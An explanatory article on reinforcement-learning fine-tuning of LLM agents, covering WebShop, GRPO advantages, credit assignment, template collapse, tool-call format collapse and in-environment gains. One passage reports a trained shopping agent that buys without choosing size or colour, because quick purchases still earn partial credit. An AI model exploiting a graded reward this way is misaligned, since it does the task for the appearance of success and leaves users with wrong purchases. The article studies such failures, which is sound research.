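# Reinforcement learning fine-tuning of LLM agents: effects on multi-step tasks and on general reasoning

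## LLM agents, reinforcement learning and the two questions

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop with another program, called its environment, such as a shopping website, a search engine or a puzzle. The model writes an action, the environment carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model reads that result before writing the next action. Web-browsing assistants and coding agents work this way.

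Developers increasingly train these agents by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts whole tasks, the environment scores the result of each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Scores on the training tasks usually rise, but it is much less clear how much the model improves on other tasks.

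### One task, turn by turn

In *WebShop*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built a simulated online shop from 1.18 million real Amazon products and collected 12,087 written shopping requests for it. One request is for easy-to-install white blackout shades, 66 inches wide and 66 inches high.

The task starts on a search page, where the only possible action is to type a query. Yao and colleagues recorded the clicks of a human shopper, who first searched for something close to the full wording of the request, opened one of the results and went back. Product listings tend to abbreviate words like "inches" and "width", so the shopper tried again with "66 x 66 blackout shades". The shopper then opened a different product, selected the right size, selected the white cordless version and clicked Buy. These eight actions earned the maximum reward of 1.0.

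An LLM agent moves through the same pages, but it also writes out some reasoning before each action. The pattern of thought, action and observation comes from *ReAct* (2022), a paper on prompting language models to act. In a WebShop attempt printed in *ReSpAct* (2024), the agent is looking for a toothbrush that is easy to carry. It writes that the other listings do not mention this, and chooses the first one for that reason. Such thoughts stay in the model's input for the rest of the attempt, so they can influence everything that follows. In a household task from *ReAct*, a failing attempt succeeded after a person deleted one false sentence from the agent's reasoning and added hints to a later thought.

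The full record of an attempt is its trajectory. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, write it as

τ = {u, (a₀, o₀), (a₁, o₁), …, (aₙ, oₙ)}

where u is the instruction, each a is one turn's reasoning and action together, and each o is the observation that came back. The trajectory ends when the agent finishes the task or exhausts its turn budget, the largest number of turns it may take. In WebShop, Xi and colleagues allow 10 turns during training and 20 during testing. Ten is enough for the shades. It would not have been enough for another of the recorded shoppers, who compared several hand-painted pillow covers, returned to the first, and needed 17 actions to earn full marks.

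WebShop pays its reward once, at the moment of purchase. A reward of this kind, given at the end for the result, is an outcome reward. The shop computes it as

reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the limit) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

For example, a request for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have puffy soles and cost under $90 contains two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the color) and a price limit, so the denominator is 4. An agent that buys a waterproof, soft-soled sneaker for $80 in the wrong color earns 3/4. The type match lowers the reward when the purchase shares the requested attributes but is clearly a different kind of product. Only a reward of 1 counts as a success.

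The best-known failure in RL for agents already appears here. On the blackout shades task, an agent that Yao and colleagues trained searched, opened a product and bought it without choosing a size or a color. It received a reward of 0.2. That single number doesn't show which of the three actions was at fault, or which missing action would have helped.

Researchers define "dense" rewards differently. Xi and colleagues call WebShop's reward dense because it can take values between 0 and 1. In *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, a survey of RL environments, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) use the term only for signals that arrive frequently during a task. By this definition, WebShop's reward is sparse. "Graded" is the safer word for a reward that allows partial credit but comes only at the end.

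### The recurring environments

Most controlled studies of agent training draw on a small stock of text environments. They are cheap to run and they score attempts automatically.

| Environment | What the agent has to do | Typical actions |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Buy a product that fits a written request | search, click |
| SearchQA | Answer a factual question with the help of a search engine | search, answer |
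| TextCraft | Make a target item from raw materials by following Minecraft-style recipes | get, craft, check inventory |
| ALFWorld | Do a chore in a house described in text, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere | go to, open, take, put, heat, clean |
| BabyAI | Reach or move colored objects in a grid of rooms ("go to the yellow ball") | turn, move forward, go to, pick up |
| SciWorld | Carry out a school-level science experiment in a simulated laboratory, such as testing whether a material conducts electricity | move, pick up, mix, use an instrument |
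| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares; the agent cannot pull, so a box in a corner may be stuck for good | up, down, left, right |
| FrozenLake | Cross a grid of ice to a goal without falling into a hole; in the slippery version some moves go sideways | up, down, left, right |

Xi and colleagues use the first five. Their training budgets range from 5 turns in SearchQA to 30 in ALFWorld, with 10 in BabyAI and 15 in TextCraft. The environments also differ in how much help they give the agent. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, whereas ALFWorld responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens."

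Luo and colleagues define an environment by its possible states, its actions and the rules that lead from one state to the next. A task adds a goal and a starting point. Buying shades and buying sneakers in WebShop are therefore two tasks in one environment, and an agent trained on one can use everything it learned about the shop's buttons and pages on the other. That knowledge no longer applies when the agent moves to a different environment, such as ALFWorld. When a study reports that an agent "generalizes", it matters a great deal whether it tested the agent on a new task in the same environment or in a new environment.

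### Imitation and reinforcement

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further. In research on agents, the base model is the model before the RL being studied, even if it has already been fine-tuned in other ways. Xi and colleagues, for example, use Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as base models. These have roughly 3 and 7 billion weights, and their developer had already fine-tuned both to follow instructions.

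There are two main ways to fine-tune an agent. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses trajectories produced by people or a stronger model, and trains the agent's model to make each recorded action more likely in the situation where it occurred. The model gets guidance at every step, but it never acts in the environment during this training, so it can't learn from the consequences of its own actions. It also picks up any careless habits in the demonstrations.

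RL fine-tuning needs no demonstrations. The model makes its own attempts, often several at the same task, and the update favors whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. GRPO, the most common algorithm for LLM agents, scores each attempt against the others at the same task. This training lets a model find strategies that no demonstrator showed it. However, the feedback covers only the attempt as a whole, and the model must already succeed occasionally, because there is nothing to reinforce if every attempt earns zero.

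Yao and colleagues tried both methods in 2022, with models tiny by today's standards. A 12-layer BERT model chose which button to click, and a separate model wrote the search queries. After imitating about 1,000 human trajectories, the agent averaged 59.9 out of 100 and fully succeeded on 29.1% of test requests. The researchers then applied RL to the clicking model. The average score rose to 62.4, while the success rate barely changed, at 28.7%. Attempts became roughly half as long. The agent matched attributes, product types and prices better, but chose the right options less often.

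That is a sensible response to the reward, because the agent can easily earn partial credit with a quick purchase, and checking sizes and colors takes extra turns. It also means that whether RL improved the agent depends on which column of the results one reads.

When Yao and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and applied RL directly to BERT, the agent did worse than a fixed rule that pastes the request into the search box and buys the first result. Current LLMs start from a better position. In Xi and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averages 28.6 out of 100 on WebShop before any agent training, so RL has some good attempts to learn from at the start.

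### Counting successes

The basic measure of an agent is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds. Because LLMs generate text partly at random, the same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so researchers repeat the test. Xi and colleagues report avg@8, which they calculate by running every test task eight times, averaging the eight results, then averaging over all tasks. Where the reward is either 0 or 1, as in SearchQA, TextCraft and ALFWorld, avg@8 estimates pass@1.

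The figures for WebShop and BabyAI are average rewards, not success rates. The 7-billion model's WebShop figure of 28.59 cannot be a success rate, because it comes from 200 test tasks with eight attempts each, and no whole number of successes out of 1,600 gives 28.59%. The difference is easy to miss because the table prints all five environments side by side, but it can be large. The 2022 agent had an average score in the sixties and a success rate below 30%.

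Using eight runs reduces the chance variation between attempts, but not the variation that comes from which tasks are in the test set. The TextCraft and BabyAI test sets are small, with 100 and 90 tasks, so differences of a point or two on them deserve little weight.

Agents with the same average success rate can also differ greatly in how consistently they succeed on individual tasks. The evaluation organization METR gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and varied from run to run on the rest. Training could raise pass@1 by making the agent more reliable on tasks it sometimes solves, or by enabling it to solve some that it always failed. To tell these apart, researchers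 use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

### The two questions

Does RL fine-tuning make agents better at multi-step tasks? Does it also change how they reason about mathematics, science or logic problems that involve no environment?

The blackout shades example shows why neither answer is obvious. An agent that learns to earn the full reward on such requests might have learned that this shop's listings abbreviate measurements and that it should set the options before clicking Buy, which would not help outside a shop. Or it might have learned to rephrase a query when the results look poor and to check every condition before committing to an answer, which would help with almost any task. Most likely it learned some of each. The WebShop score rises in either case, so the score alone can't show which kind of habit the agent learned. The training could also damage abilities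 the model had before.

People who forecast AI progress need to know which of these is happening. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecast for AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to 2027. They relied heavily on METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it did in the past. How far such a speed-up can go depends partly on whether skill at checkable work, where RL is easiest to apply, carries over to work that needs judgment. The early evidence is mixed at best. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful.

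Safety evaluators also need to know how far the gains from RL generalize. If a developer trains a model on coding environments and it improves only on similar tasks, evaluators can concentrate their tests on those tasks. But if the training also strengthens general planning, earlier tests of unrelated dangerous abilities are out of date and must be rerun. A benchmark that resembles the training environments would make a narrow improvement look like a broad one.

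The length of task that frontier models can complete, measured by how long a human would need, doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). This trend across successive models cannot isolate what RL contributed, because newer models also differ in their pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. METR also runs each model inside a scaffold, a program that supplies tools and manages the loop, which it chooses and adjusts to suit the model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) adds that heavier use of RL arrived within months of models beginning to write out long reasoning and developers spending more computing power on each answer.

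Controlled comparisons can separate these causes. Xi and colleagues train copies of one base model in different environments, then test every copy on the same tasks with the same 20-turn limit, so any difference from the base model reflects the training and some sampling noise. But most experiments of this kind use open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and their results may not hold for the much larger models behind METR's trend.

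## How an agent is trained on whole trajectories, and how training fails

In each step of an RL run, the agent attempts a set of tasks, the attempts are scored, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly. A run often repeats this step a few hundred times. Xi and colleagues sample 8 attempts per task. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a study of how this training fails, uses 8 tasks per step with 16 attempts at each, for up to 400 steps. An attempt may contain dozens of actions and thousands of words, but the algorithm receives a single number for all of it, which causes much of the trouble in training.

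### One training step

For the blackout shades request, eight copies of the shop open on the same search page, and the model shops in each one. The attempts soon diverge. Suppose two end with the right purchase and six don't. To keep the arithmetic simple, the right purchase earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0.

RL researchers call the model a policy and write it π_θ, where θ stands for the weights. π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action a after the history s. The goal is to raise J(θ), the average reward over the model's own attempts. Xi and colleagues start from the standard formula for this, the policy gradient:

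∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The term ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction to move the weights to make the action taken at turn t more probable. The formula adds up these directions over all turns, multiplies the sum by the trajectory's reward R(τ), and averages over attempts (E denotes the average). The training program then moves the weights a small distance in the resulting direction. This requires no information about how the shop works, since the formula contains only rewards and the probabilities of the model's own actions.

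With a handful of attempts, this estimate is very noisy. The agent that bought shades without choosing a size or a color earned 0.2, so the formula would make its hasty actions more likely, though less so than actions that earned 1.0. If all eight attempts happened to be hasty, the model would learn to act hastily. The usual fix is to subtract a baseline from the reward, which is an estimate of what the model normally earns on this task. Subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the attempt leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and can greatly reduce the noise. The reward minus the baseline is called the attempt's advantage.

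GRPO, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to the *DeepSeekMath* paper, takes its baseline from the group of attempts itself:

A = (R − mean) / std

The mean and standard deviation here are computed over the rewards in the group. In the example, the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The update therefore makes the actions in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the six failed ones less likely. The exact values depend on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by 7 instead of 8 gives advantages of +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.

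If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by it.) As *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out, the group then adds nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. The same happens if all eight succeed. The model therefore learns only from tasks where its attempts earn different rewards, such as those it solves on some attempts but not others.

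Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies reward differences in groups whose rewards vary little. A lone success among eight attempts gets an advantage of +2.65, while each of four successes gets +1. With graded rewards, a group with four attempts at 0.74 and four at 0.76 produces advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if four had failed completely and four had succeeded. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) warn in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* that this gives very easy and very hard tasks too much weight, and they also test a version without the division.

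An agent's trajectory contains both text the model wrote and text from its environment, and training should update the model only on the text it wrote. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) describes the usual mask, which multiplies the training signal by 1 for each token (word piece) the model wrote and by 0 for each token from the environment. Without the mask, the model would also learn to imitate search results. With it, the model still reads the environment's text and acts on it.

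Masking has a modest measured benefit on final accuracy. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports that a LLaMA-3.2-3B search agent averaged 36.07 across seven question-answering benchmarks when trained with the mask and 34.53 without it. The reward during training dropped more visibly without the mask. *Search-R1* (2025) also found that masking gave steadier training and better results for Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

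### Limiting how far the model moves

Two further devices keep the weights from changing too fast. The first is clipping. Wang and colleagues collect 128 trajectories and then update on 32 at a time, so by the later updates the model is no longer quite the one that made the attempts. GRPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ = π_θ(a | s) / π_old(a | s), which compares an action's probability under the current weights with its probability under the weights that sampled it. In place of ρA, it maximizes

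min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip holds ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, an action from a successful attempt gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%. An action from a failed attempt gets no further push once its probability has fallen by 20%. The limit is local, however. The next batch starts from the new weights, and small permitted changes can add up over hundreds of steps.

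The second device, the KL penalty, discourages that accumulated drift. It subtracts β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) from the objective, where π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from the start of training and β sets the penalty's strength. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over the current model's outputs. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities become more different. Unlike π_old, π_ref is not replaced with every new batch.

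GRPO estimates the divergence token by token as r − 1 − log r, where r = π_ref/π_θ. Suppose the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.25 and the frozen copy gives it 0.5. The plain log ratio would give a negative distance, −0.69, whereas the GRPO estimate is 0.31. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the GRPO estimate is never negative and varies less from sample to sample, which helps stability. The penalty applies to every attempt, whatever its reward.

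### One score for every action

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for GRPO with agents in which every action receives the advantage of its whole trajectory. The human shopper who earned full marks for the shades began with an unsuccessful search, opened a product and went back. If an agent did the same in one of the two successful attempts, its useless search would get an advantage of +1.73, the same as choosing the right size. A well-worded search in a failed attempt would get −0.58.

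Working out which actions deserve the reward is the credit assignment problem. GRPO handles it crudely, by giving every action in an attempt the same credit, but the errors tend to cancel. A useless search doesn't raise the chance of success, so over many attempts it earns no credit on average. Longer tasks need more attempts for the errors to average out. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the problem, puts typical agent trajectories at 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software-engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A wrong tool call at turn 3 can make such an attempt fail, and dozens of sensible later actions are then penalized too.

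The direct way to measure an action's contribution would be to restore the environment to the moment before it, try the action and an alternative, continue both in the same way, and compare the rewards. Zhang proves that this gives an unbiased estimate if the restored state is the same as the original. A text log may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. In Zhang's example, an agent's action always matches a hidden coin flip and its reward is always 1. The log never shows what the other action would have earned on the same flip, so either action could be better on average.

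Restarting from every step takes too much computation for routine training, so researchers use approximations. The oldest is a learned value function, or critic, a second network trained to predict the reward the agent will eventually earn from its current position. PPO (proximal policy optimization), from which GRPO takes its clipping, uses a critic. If the critic predicts a reward of 0.5 on the results page and 0.2 after the agent clicks on an unsuitable product, that click gets a negative signal, even if the agent later recovers. *FIPO* (2026) similarly notes that PPO can give each token its own signal, while GRPO gives all tokens the same one. But a critic requires memory and tuning, and its predictions can be wrong.

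Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, gets a finer signal without a critic. It works because eight attempts at one task often pass through the same state, such as the same results page. GiGPO keeps the GRPO advantage for the whole trajectory and adds a second one, which compares the actions that different attempts (or the same attempt at different times) took from that state. It compares them by discounted return, which is the later reward multiplied by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay.

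In GiGPO's WebShop illustration, one agent clicks the second item on the results page, finds it is wrong, goes back, clicks the first item and succeeds. Another clicks "Next Page" from the same results page and eventually fails. If γ = 0.9 and the purchase comes directly after the click on the first item, that click has a return of 0.9. The click on the second item comes two steps earlier, so its return is 0.9³ = 0.73, and "Next Page" gets 0. Subtracting the mean of the three returns, 0.54, gives advantages of +0.36, +0.19 and −0.54. The order is right, but GiGPO only reduces the credit problem, because the mistaken click still gets a positive advantage when the agent recovers from it.

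Feng and colleagues compared the methods on two Qwen2.5-Instruct models, with the same training settings throughout and three random seeds. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent training | 4.1 | 5.2 | 14.8 | 7.8 |
| PPO with critic | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
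| GiGPO, dividing by std | 86.7 | 65.0 | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| GiGPO, not dividing | 86.1 | 67.4 | 90.2 | 75.2 |

GiGPO beats GRPO by 7 to 14 points in every comparison. On ALFWorld, PPO scores far below GRPO with the small model and slightly above it with the larger one, although that lead is within the variation between seeds. The algorithms also shared identical settings, which may not suit them all equally well, so the table is weak evidence against critics in general. GiGPO's extra computation takes only about half a second of a roughly six-minute training step.

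GiGPO depends on recurring states. In ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, more than 65% of the step-level groups contained at least two actions, partly because untrained agents wander in circles. On the open web, two visits seldom show exactly the same page, and GiGPO then falls back to plain GRPO. *TAPO* (2026) describes the grouping as matching states by what the environment displays, which can miss differences in what the agent has already done. For example, a results page looks the same whether or not the agent has already inspected the second item, but clicking on that item makes sense only the first time.

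Newer methods get the missing detail from other sources. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) uses the syntax of shell commands to divide credit among a terminal agent's actions. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model picks out one stretch of a trajectory, and new attempts from there measure how much that stretch mattered. This comes close to Zhang's direct test, but runs the extra attempts only where the judge predicts they will be worthwhile.

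### Template collapse

Wang and colleagues repeatedly found what they call template collapse in agents trained by RL, where an agent's reasoning varies in wording but doesn't address the specific problem. For example, a Sokoban agent might open every puzzle with a fluent paragraph about locating the box, planning a path and avoiding corners, but never mention where the box is in that puzzle. Most of their experiments use Qwen2.5-3B.

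Developers usually watch for degenerate output by tracking entropy, a measure of how varied the text is. Entropy misses template collapse, and a standard identity shows why. Let X be everything the model has read before it reasons, and Z the reasoning it then writes:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z), the total variety of the reasoning across all inputs, is the sum of two parts. H(Z | X) is the variety that remains for a fixed input, which is what entropy monitoring tracks. I(X; Z), the mutual information, is how much the reasoning reveals about which input prompted it. A model that writes one distinct, fixed text for each of 64 equally common puzzles has an H(Z) of 6 bits, all of it mutual information. A model that picks uniformly at random from 64 stock texts, whatever the puzzle, also has an H(Z) of 6 bits, but all of it is H(Z | X). The second model therefore scores higher on H(Z | X)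 even though its reasoning does not depend on the puzzle.

Nobody can compute mutual information exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues use a retrieval test. They take a piece of reasoning from training and calculate how likely the model would be to produce it after each prompt in the batch. They then guess that it came from the prompt with the highest probability. If the reasoning depends on the task, the guess is usually right. Under complete collapse with 64 prompts, it is right one time in 64, or 1.56%. The test needs no other model and no extra attempts.

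In unfiltered training runs, this score fell before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with final performance. The entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14, so higher entropy was weakly associated with worse performance.

A correlation of 0.39 is moderate, and some of those runs differed in the strength of a filter that Wang and colleagues designed to improve both quantities. Individual runs can also depart sharply from the pattern. In one set of Sokoban experiments, the run with the highest retrieval accuracy (0.91) had a success rate of 16%, slightly lower than that of the unfiltered run. The most successful run reached 45% with a retrieval accuracy of only 0.36. The test seems more useful for detecting changes during a run than for ranking finished agents.

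### Why it happens, and what filtering does

Wang and colleagues explain the collapse by a low signal-to-noise ratio. In the group of eight failures, the rewards contribute nothing to the update. The KL penalty still acts, and so does the entropy bonus, a term that developers often add to keep outputs varied. Neither depends on whether the reasoning suited the task. A group whose rewards are almost equal is nearly as bad, because the size of the reward-driven part of the update has an upper bound:

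‖g_task(x)‖ ≤ C · √Var(R | x)

Here Var(R | x) is the variance of the rewards for task x, and C depends on how sensitive the model's probabilities are to its weights. When Wang and colleagues sorted tasks into six groups by reward variance, the reward-driven gradient grew steadily from the lowest group to the highest. The gradient from the two regularizing terms stayed flat. (The bound assumes advantages without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division scales small differences back up, which in a low-variance group mostly amplifies noise.)

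An experiment tested whether reward variance has a causal effect by training four Sokoban agents, each on a different quarter of the tasks ranked by variance. Success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0% from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, and the mutual-information score fell from 0.95 to 0.73.

This is good evidence that low-variance groups make poor training material, but weaker evidence that the regularizers erase the link between task and reasoning. If they did, weakening the regularizers should restore the link, but varying their strength mainly changed entropy and had little effect on mutual information. According to an appendix to the paper, a model close to its frozen copy in KL terms must also be close to it in mutual information. If so, the KL penalty should protect the link, provided the original model had it.

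The remedy follows from the variance result alone. Before each update, the program ranks the tasks by reward variance and keeps the top ones until they account for 90% of the total variance. On Sokoban, this kept an average of 3.2 of the 8 tasks, or about 51 of the 128 trajectories. Because fewer trajectories entered the update, each training step took 26% to 41% less time.

With Qwen2.5-3B and PPO, filtering raised the best success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9% and on FrozenLake from 67.0% to 77.9%. Success rates on two mathematical tasks were already above 90% and hardly changed. With GRPO, Sokoban rose from 12.1% to 21.1%, but FrozenLake fell from 70.9% to 67.9%. With PPO on the 7-billion-parameter version, filtering raised Sokoban by about 5 points and lowered FrozenLake by 0.6.

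These figures are the best validation results at any point in a run, so they don't show whether the agent still performed well at the end. The gains also vary widely between the paper's experiments, from about 3 to about 20 points for the same 3-billion-parameter model and 90% filter on Sokoban, so their direction is more trustworthy than their size.

Filtering works best when reward variance differs widely between tasks. On Sokoban, the spread of the variances was larger than their mean. In a FrozenLake experiment where the spread was only a third of the mean, filtering discarded useful attempts along with useless ones and lowered the score by 5 points. The benefit also disappeared when Wang and colleagues made 80% or more of the moves in FrozenLake random, because rewards then varied by luck.

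### Collapse of the tool-call format

Template collapse leaves the output format intact. In Wang and colleagues' runs, agents with low mutual information still followed the required format almost perfectly. Training can also break the format while much of the underlying ability survives. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied this second kind of failure in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on 300 tasks from BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model must call several software tools during a conversation.

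Training with GRPO alone lowered the first model's average score from 3.5 to 0 and the second's from 12.5 to 1.5. Hao and colleagues traced the failure to control tokens, which the surrounding program uses to detect where a tool call begins or a turn ends. During training, these tokens first began to appear in the middle of ordinary sentences. Later, the model mostly opened a tool call and immediately ended its turn.

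The collapsed 1.5-billion-parameter model could still use tools when the format changed. Hao and colleagues tested it on a second benchmark, ACEBench, once in the tool-call format from training and once in a different one. In the training format it scored 0, against 31.6 for the untrained model. In the unfamiliar format it scored 24.75, against 26.0. The trained model could therefore still make at least single, simple tool calls. The test can't show whether it kept any ability to handle multi-turn tasks, because both models scored 0 on that part of ACEBench in the unfamiliar format.

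RL helped little or did harm even when the model was first taught the format by supervised fine-tuning on correct examples. Fine-tuning brought the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average to 16.75, and RL then added only half a point. Qwen3-1.7B reached 20 with fine-tuning alone, and RL then reduced its score to 0. Adding correct trajectories to the RL groups, or giving the model hints during its attempts, didn't prevent the collapse either.

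Alternating between imitation and RL worked better. In one version, the program collects every task on which all of the model's attempts failed, since GRPO has no signal on those tasks. It trains the model to imitate the correct solutions, then returns to RL. This raised the averages to 20.0 and 23.25. A second version adds reflections on the model's attempts, written by a language model, to the training examples. It reached 25.75 with the smaller model and 19.5 with the other.

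Both versions of the method improved the smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on the training benchmark but made it worse at tool use on ACEBench. In the unfamiliar format, its score fell from 26.0 before training to 8.75 with the first version and 12.0 with the second. In the familiar format, it fell from 31.6 to 21.6 with the first version and 25.8 with the second. The study tested only two models, both under 2 billion parameters, with 300 training tasks, so it can't show how often larger agents fail this way.

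## Gains on the tasks and environments used in training

The best-supported finding about RL for LLM agents is that they usually become much better at tasks in the environment they trained in, as long as the training run doesn't collapse. Several groups have reproduced this with different models, algorithms and environments, and many of the gains are too large to be due to chance. Most of the tests use new tasks in the same environment, so the agents haven't simply memorized solutions.

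### Five environments, two model sizes

Xi and colleagues used GRPO to train a separate copy of each Qwen2.5 model in each of their five environments. The number of training tasks ranged from 444 in TextCraft to 4,000 in SearchQA, and the test sets contained 90 to 400 other tasks. The table gives each model's average score over eight runs of every test task. The last column shows the 7-billion-parameter model's gain as a fraction of the gap between its starting score and 100.

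| Environment | 3B before | 3B after | 7B before | 7B after | Share of 7B shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 13.2 | 91.8 | 26.6 | 92.0 | 89% |
| WebShop | 15.3 | 87.9 | 28.6 | 86.5 | 81% |
| TextCraft | 14.5 | 73.9 | 33.6 | 80.9 | 71% |
| BabyAI | 61.6 | 86.6 | 67.0 | 88.8 | 66% |
| SearchQA | 23.7 | 41.8 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 22% |

Training raised the larger model's score by 58 points on WebShop and 22 on BabyAI. The untrained model already did well on BabyAI, so the smaller gain there still closed two-thirds of the gap to the maximum score. SearchQA's gain was modest even as a share of this gap. The shares for the 3-billion-parameter model are within 5 percentage points of the larger model's in every environment, so over this narrow range of sizes, the environment matters more than the model. After training, the smaller model also outscores the untrained larger one in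 all of them.

The WebShop figures are average rewards, which make the agent look better than its success rate does. Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026) report both measures in *Agentic-OPD* for a Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct agent they trained with GRPO. Its average score rose from 10.4 to 80.6 and its success rate from 2.5% to 63.0%, so an agent with a high score can still get more than a third of its purchases wrong. *ARLArena* found two habits behind the failures that remain after RL on WebShop: agents go back and forth between pages, and they sometimes buy before checking every condition, as the 2022 agent did with the blackout shades.

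Some of the 7-billion-parameter model's results contain a misprint. Xi and colleagues report ALFWorld scores of 97.7 on easy test tasks and 97.2 on hard ones, which cannot average to the overall score of 92.0. The TextCraft and BabyAI figures are also inconsistent. The discrepancies are between 2 and 5 points, which doesn't threaten the main result but does matter when comparing training methods.

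### From easy tasks to hard ones

An agent could score well on new tasks only because they are about as hard as the ones it practiced. To test this, Xi and colleagues split the tasks into easy and hard groups by how well the 7-billion-parameter model did on them before fine-tuning, then trained on one group at a time.

Training on easy WebShop tasks alone raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Training on all the tasks raised it to 81.9, so the easy tasks alone were enough for 93% of the improvement. The 17.4 baseline could be too low if it came from the same runs used to sort the tasks, because some tasks would have been classed as hard through bad luck. But the 3-billion-parameter model was not used to sort the tasks, and it improved just as much, from 10.6 to 75.3.

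Training on easy tasks helped less where hard tasks require more than familiarity with the environment. On hard TextCraft tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 16.0 to 47.4 after training on easy tasks and to 57.3 after training on hard ones. On hard SearchQA questions, its score rose from 10.4 to 21.1 after easy training and to 27.0 after hard training.

Xi and colleagues also tried a curriculum, training on the easy group first and the hard group second. The curriculum gave the highest overall score in five of the ten combinations of model and environment, which falls short of their conclusion that it works best in most cases. It beat training on a random mixture in seven of the ten, but its average advantage across all ten was only 0.6 points. The order of the two stages had a more consistent effect, with easy-to-hard beating hard-to-easy in nine of ten cases, by about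 2 points on average.

A difference of five percentage points between two training runs could be luck. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, trained eight copies of Qwen3.5-4B on logic puzzles with identical settings but different random seeds. The copy with the best validation score reached 78.0% on the test set, and the one with the worst reached 73.0%.

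Training can also make agents faster. After the 3-billion-parameter model was trained on easy BabyAI tasks, its average attempt fell from 10.76 turns to 4.19, and from about 625 tokens to 161. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained model misjudges the position of a yellow ball it has to reach and wanders before finding it, while the trained model goes straight to the ball.

### Longer tasks: apps, code and the web

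AppWorld is much closer to the work people want agents to do than BabyAI and WebShop, which are small environments with few actions. It simulates nine everyday apps, including email, payments, shopping and a phone, and the agent operates them by writing Python code that can call any of 457 functions. One task is to send a payment reminder to every roommate who has left a request unanswered for 30 days or more. Automatic checks then test whether the agent made the right changes and no others.

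*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, Apple, February 2025) was an early demonstration that RL works at this scale. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 72 AppWorld tasks, built from 24 scenarios, with up to 40 interactions per attempt. Success rose from 39.2% to 71.3% on the standard test set, and from 21.0% to 45.7% on a harder set that includes apps absent from training. OpenAI's o1, a leading reasoning model at the time, scored 61.9% and 36.7% on the two sets without training on AppWorld.

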